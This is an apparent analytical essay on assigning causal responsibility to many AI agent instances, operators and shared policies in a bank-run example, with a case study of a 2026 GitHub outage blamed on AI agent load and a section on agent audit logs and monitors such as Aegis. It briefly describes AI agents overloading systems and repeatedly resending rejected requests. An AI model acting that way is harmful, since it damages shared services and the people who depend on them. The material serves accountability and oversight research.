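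The original instances act as before, but each is now less responsible. Each one's share of responsibility halves, however many withdrawals it takes to make the bank fail. Its Chockler–Halpern degree also halves if one withdrawal is enough. If it takes 10,000, the degree falls from 1 to 1/10,001, because an instance that could have saved the bank alone would now need 10,000 others to hold back too.

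This correctly describes what an instance could have prevented, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which instances to investigate. Suppose a regulator ignores any instance whose degree is below 1%, and ten withdrawals are enough to ruin a small bank. If an operator ran ten instances that each made one withdrawal, the regulator would investigate every instance. If the operator ran 110, each would have a degree of 1/101, and the operator would avoid investigation by making eleven times as many withdrawals as were needed to ruin the bank.

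Operators lose much less responsibility than instances do when the number of copies grows. Under the rule that Alechina and colleagues use for agents with several tasks, an operator's degree is the largest fraction of a joint cause that it controls. An operator that runs all the instances keeps a degree of 1 when their number doubles. If a rival runs the 10,000 new instances, the original operator's degree falls to 1/2 at a threshold of 1 and to 2/3 at a threshold of 5,001. At thresholds of 9,999 and 10,000, it stays above 0.999.

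### Counting acts or counting operators

An operator's share of responsibility still depends on whether we count acts or operators. Suppose a large operator runs 9,999 copies of an agent and a small one runs a single agent. All 10,000 agents withdraw money from the bank, and any one withdrawal would be enough to ruin it. If we count acts, the small operator's share is 1/10,000. If we count operators, its share is 1/2, because there are two and either alone would have ruined the bank. The Shapley value and the Chockler–Halpern degree give the same share in each case.

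The small operator's share of 1/2 seems fair, even though the large operator did the same thing 9,999 times. The bank fails only once, and the small operator's agent would have ruined it even if the large operator had never existed. The small operator would have a good argument for owing almost nothing if the damage grew with each withdrawal.

At other thresholds, counting operators assigns the small one too little responsibility. Suppose two withdrawals are enough to cause the outcome. The large operator's copies are enough without the small operator's agent, but that agent is never enough without them. If each operator runs either all of its agents or none, the small operator is never critical and its degree of responsibility is 0, although its withdrawal was just like the others. The same is true at every threshold from two to 9,999.

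We can avoid this by letting the large operator's variable take any value from 0 to 9,999. Under the original definition of causation, we can imagine that exactly q − 1 of the large operator's copies withdraw. This one change makes the small operator critical, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2. Halpern's modified definition still gives the small operator 0, because changing the large operator's variable alone is enough to save the bank. The two definitions disagree in the same way about the two companies that pollute a river.

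An operator's NESS share can also fall when it takes over another operator's instance. Felsenthal and Machover give an example about shareholders that applies equally to operators. One operator runs six instances, another runs five, and five more run one each. The bank fails if 11 instances withdraw, and all 16 do. The largest operator's NESS share is 11/23, or 47.8%. If it takes over one of the single instances and everyone still withdraws, its share falls to 17/36, or 47.2%, although it now controls more of the withdrawals. On Felsenthal and Machover's own measure, its responsibility is 1 in both cases, because the bank cannot fail without it. Its Shapley value rises from 11/21 to 8/15, as one would expect.

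### A variable for the policy that all the copies share

The instances withdraw together because they follow the same policy, the rule that determines what an instance does in response to its inputs. The calculations so far leave out this shared policy. Halpern observes that if a model has no variable for smoking, we can't conclude from it that smoking caused someone's lung cancer. Similarly, if a model has variables only for the instances, we can't conclude from it that their policy was a cause.

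We therefore add a variable that is 1 if the policy is on (it tells instances to withdraw) and 0 if it is off. Each instance withdraws if and only if the policy is on, and the bank fails if at least q instances withdraw. Switching the policy off would have saved the bank at every threshold, so the policy is a but-for cause of the failure. Halpern proves that a but-for cause counts as a cause under all three versions of the definition (the original, the 2005 update and the modified one). The policy's degree of responsibility is therefore 1.

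The instances are harder to assess, because adding the policy changes their degrees under some definitions but not others.

| Definition | Policy | Instance, q = 1 | Instance, q = 5,001 | Instance, q = 9,999 | Instance, q = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any version, with no policy variable | – | 1/10,000 | 1/5,000 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Original | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Updated in 2005 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/5,000 | 1/2 | 1 |
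| Modified | 1 | 1/10,000 | 1/5,000 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Original, if no instance may depart from the policy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original definition, each instance has a degree of 1/2 at every threshold below 10,000. With a threshold of 5,001, for example, we can switch the policy off but hold 5,000 of the other instances at their actual behaviour, which was to withdraw. The remaining 4,999 follow the policy and do nothing. The bank then fails if our instance withdraws and survives if it doesn't, as AC2(a) requires. AC2(b) also holds, because resetting any of the remaining instances to its actual behaviour only adds withdrawals. Holding variables at their actual values doesn't count as a change, so the only change is to the policy, and the degree is 1/(1 + 1).

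This result is hard to defend because it depends on a situation in which 5,000 instances keep withdrawing after the policy that makes them withdraw is gone, which the original rule counts as a single change. The 2005 update requires the bank to fail even if we make only some of the imagined settings. If we switch the policy off without holding the other instances in place, our instance is the only one that withdraws, so the update rules the situation out unless one withdrawal is enough to ruin the bank (q is 1). The update therefore gives an instance 1/2 if q is 1 and 1/9,999 if q is 2, which is no easier to defend.

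Under the modified definition, we cannot switch the policy off while we test an instance, because the contingency can only hold other variables at their actual values. To save the bank by changing instances alone, we must make n − q + 1 of them hold back. Adding the policy to a joint cause doesn't reduce this number, because the policy is a cause by itself and a cause must be minimal. The degree therefore stays at 1/(n − q + 1). Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the two earlier ones. The three versions can therefore assign these instances different degrees of responsibility, but under all three, every instance is at least part of a cause.

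An instance has a degree of responsibility of 0 only if we rule out departures from the policy. Chockler and Halpern permit this restriction, which allows only combinations of values in which every instance follows the policy. We then can't change what one instance does without changing the policy, so nothing can depend on the instance alone.

Whether to rule out departures depends on how independently the instances can act. If 10,000 copies receive identical inputs and use no randomness, it makes little sense to imagine only one of them acting differently. The policy is then the natural unit, and the instances only carry it out. But if each instance follows its own client's instructions, or an operator can stop one without stopping the others, 1/(n − q + 1) is based on departures that could really have happened.

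We can calculate responsibility for several kinds of unit at once. Suppose ten operators each run 1,000 instances of one developer's model, and the threshold is 5,001 instances. Under the modified definition, the policy has degree 1, each operator has degree 1/5 and each instance has degree 1/5,000. The bank would have survived if the policy had been switched off, if five operators had held back, or if 5,000 instances had held back. The degrees don't have to sum to a fixed total, and an investigator may want all three.

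Assigning responsibility to policies instead of instances does not always remove the surplus. If 6,000 instances follow one developer's policy, 4,000 follow another's and it takes 3,000 withdrawals to ruin the bank, either policy alone would have been enough, so neither passes the but-for test and each has degree 1/2. If it takes 5,000 withdrawals, the policy with 6,000 instances has degree 1 and the other has degree 0 under the modified definition, even though its 4,000 instances also withdrew. Grouping instances by policy can therefore hide contributors, just as grouping them by operator can.

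### Could an instance have held back?

These numbers are not enough to determine who deserves blame. Under the avoidance condition, an agent is responsible only if it had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome, and it is an open question whether an AI instance ever has one.

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. Suppose they stay fixed while an instance runs. Given the same weights, inputs and random numbers, the instance would withdraw every time, so in that sense it had no alternative.

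This argument may prove too much, since human choices may also follow from people's brain states and circumstances. Many philosophers think people can still be responsible, as long as they would have acted differently given a good reason. We can test an instance for this ability by rerunning it and telling it that thousands of others are about to withdraw from the same bank. If it now doesn't withdraw, it can respond to such reasons, and what matters is whether it had this information when it first ran. If it withdraws anyway, the avoidance condition probably fails for every instance with the same policy and similar inputs.

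Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an instance might withdraw 99 times out of 100 and hold back once. That small chance of holding back doesn't give the instance an alternative, just as the chance of landing tails doesn't give a coin one.

Mu and Najib hold an agent responsible only if it had another strategy that could have prevented the outcome. A strategy is a function that gives the probability of each action in each state. For an AI instance, this function is its policy, which the instance didn't choose. The developer chose how to train the model, and the operator chose its instructions. The developer could have trained it to spread large withdrawals over several days, and the operator could have achieved much the same by adding a sentence to the instructions. Both are reasonable alternatives, so the avoidance condition can hold for the developer and the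 operator even if it fails for every instance.

It may still fail for some operators. Someone who runs a single instance may not know that 9,999 others manage money at the same bank, and may reasonably think that an immediate withdrawal is best for the client. The developer can better anticipate the pattern, since it knows roughly how many copies are running and can test how they respond to the same news. This is a reason to look first at the policy, where the causal measure also gives a degree of 1.

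### An overload at GitHub

On 17 August 2026, GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, had a failure similar to the bank's. The outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes and disrupted logins, code reviews, automated builds and GitHub's own AI coding assistant. Vlad Fedorov, GitHub's chief technology officer, said that this outage and another were "capacity failures at their core" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *GitHub Outage*). The company had not expanded critical parts of the system before demand exceeded their capacity. Monthly commits, which are saved sets of changes to code, had risen from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion since April.

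Journalists connected this growth to AI. Bishop (2026), in *GitHub outage disrupts developers worldwide in latest setback for Microsoft coding platform*, reported that AI coding tools had created more demand than the platform had planned for. LeMagIT (2026), in *Face à la surcharge de l’IA agentique, GitHub accélère la réarchitecture*, reported that traffic from AI agents had overloaded GitHub and led it to redesign its architecture.

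At 2.9 billion commits a month, GitHub was receiving about 1,100 every second. Removing any one agent's commits would almost certainly not have prevented the outage, so no agent would pass the but-for test. The Shapley value could still divide responsibility for the outage into tiny shares. To calculate a Chockler–Halpern degree, we would need to know how far demand exceeded capacity, and we can't work that out from the number of commits. This case is also more complicated than the bank case because people and AI agents were using the platform together, some requests strained it far more than others, and different parts of the system had different limits.

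The but-for test does pick out one party, GitHub. With enough capacity there would have been no outage, so GitHub's failure to add it has a degree of responsibility of 1. Whoever controls the threshold in a threshold case is often in this position. Fedorov accepted GitHub's responsibility when he wrote that the growth explained the pressure on the system but did not excuse the outages.

Alejandro Forero Cuervo, an engineer who has written about how Google handles overload, thought it was a mistake to blame capacity. Tsai quotes his argument that no system has infinite capacity, so the fault is that this one collapsed when demand exceeded its limits. He thought it should have rejected the least important requests, and the programs that sent them should have slowed down and not tried again. This also matters for the avoidance condition, because an operator whose agents keep resending rejected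 requests has an obvious alternative that would contribute less to an overload.

An earlier outage shows how the but-for test can draw attention away from the load. According to *GitHub，被AI 打穿了* (宇航猿, 2026), GitHub had at least eight major incidents in the first three months of 2026, each with a different immediate cause. Before the one on 9 February, engineers had shortened the refresh time of a cache of user settings from 12 hours to 2. The resulting burst of updates set off a chain of failures, including an overload of the database that handled logins. The change passes the but-for test, but no individual request does. An investigation that stopped at the cache setting would have missed three causes that Fedorov said the incidents had in common: load was growing quickly, failures spread because services depended closely on one another, and the system had little protection against clients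 that behaved abnormally.

### What the logs must record

Investigators can use these measures only if someone kept the right records. A list of the instances that acted is enough to assign equal shares, but most of the other questions require more information.

| What investigators want to know | What the logs must contain |
|---|---|
| Which instances contributed and which were bystanders | An entry for every running instance, including those that did nothing |
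| Whether the acts were simultaneous | Times accurate enough to compare with the moment of failure |
| How many operators there were | The person or organisation behind each instance |
| Whether the instances shared a policy | The model version, instructions and settings of each instance |
| How large the surplus was | The load on the affected system and the load it could have survived |

The time of each withdrawal matters because one that arrives after the bank has failed contributes nothing to the failure. The size of the surplus is likely to be the hardest to establish, because the bank or platform has that information and it isn't in the operators' own logs.

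In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list what an investigator must establish about an agent's action: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules the agent should obey, who was responsible and whether the records are trustworthy. They show that one field missing from a log can make it impossible to check a whole class of rules, however many events the log contains. For example, if a rule says that a tool needs a user's approval and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether an agent broke the rule.

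Responsibility is easy to lose track of when agents pass work to one another. In one example from Nian and colleagues, agent A gives a task to agent B, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log shows B's call but not that A started the task, so B appears to be the only contributor. They add that when a harm results from the joint behaviour of many agents, investigators need to reconstruct the part of the interaction network that produced it, because following a single chain of delegation isn't enough. The instances at the bank may not interact at all. In that case they are connected by their policy rather than by messages, so the model version and instructions are especially important.

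Keeping better records seems practical. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that checks each action before an agent carries it out and adds a signed entry to a log that is hard to alter unnoticed. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds that a language model typically takes to respond. In tests it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. However, it recorded only the agent that acted and the session, not the full chain of delegation behind them, so the tests don't show that detailed logging can identify everyone responsible.

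Investigators can sometimes recover information lost from the logs. One method slightly changes how each agent chooses its words, which leaves a hidden statistical signature in its text. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text (measured in word fragments) to the right agent. When the researchers removed every label identifying the agents, it scored only 21–24% on a measure of correct attribution, though other methods scored at most about 4%. Thousands of copies would be a much harder test, because each would need its own signature. The method also works only on text that agents write, so it would not show which agent made a withdrawal that left no text.

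Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, is more pessimistic about existing records. He assesses how fully four kinds of automated decision system supply six kinds of information that an investigator would need, such as the context and logic of a decision and whether a person overrode it. Systems that follow explicit rules supply five of the six fully, while systems of AI agents supply none, because decisions, evidence and responsibility are scattered among many components. He analysed typical designs and did not measure working systems, and the successful logging in the Aegis tests suggests that "none" is too strong. But the difficulty is real when agents from several companies work together and each company keeps only its own part of the record.

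Solozobov's scheme also allows lighter records when full ones would be too expensive, including a tier that keeps detailed information for only a sample of decisions. This saving would be tempting with thousands of instances. A random sample of the withdrawals could give a good estimate of how many instances acted and what proportion belonged to each operator, which might be enough to divide a bill among the large operators. But the sample would probably miss an operator with a single instance, even though that operator could be half responsible if one withdrawal was enough to ruin the bank.
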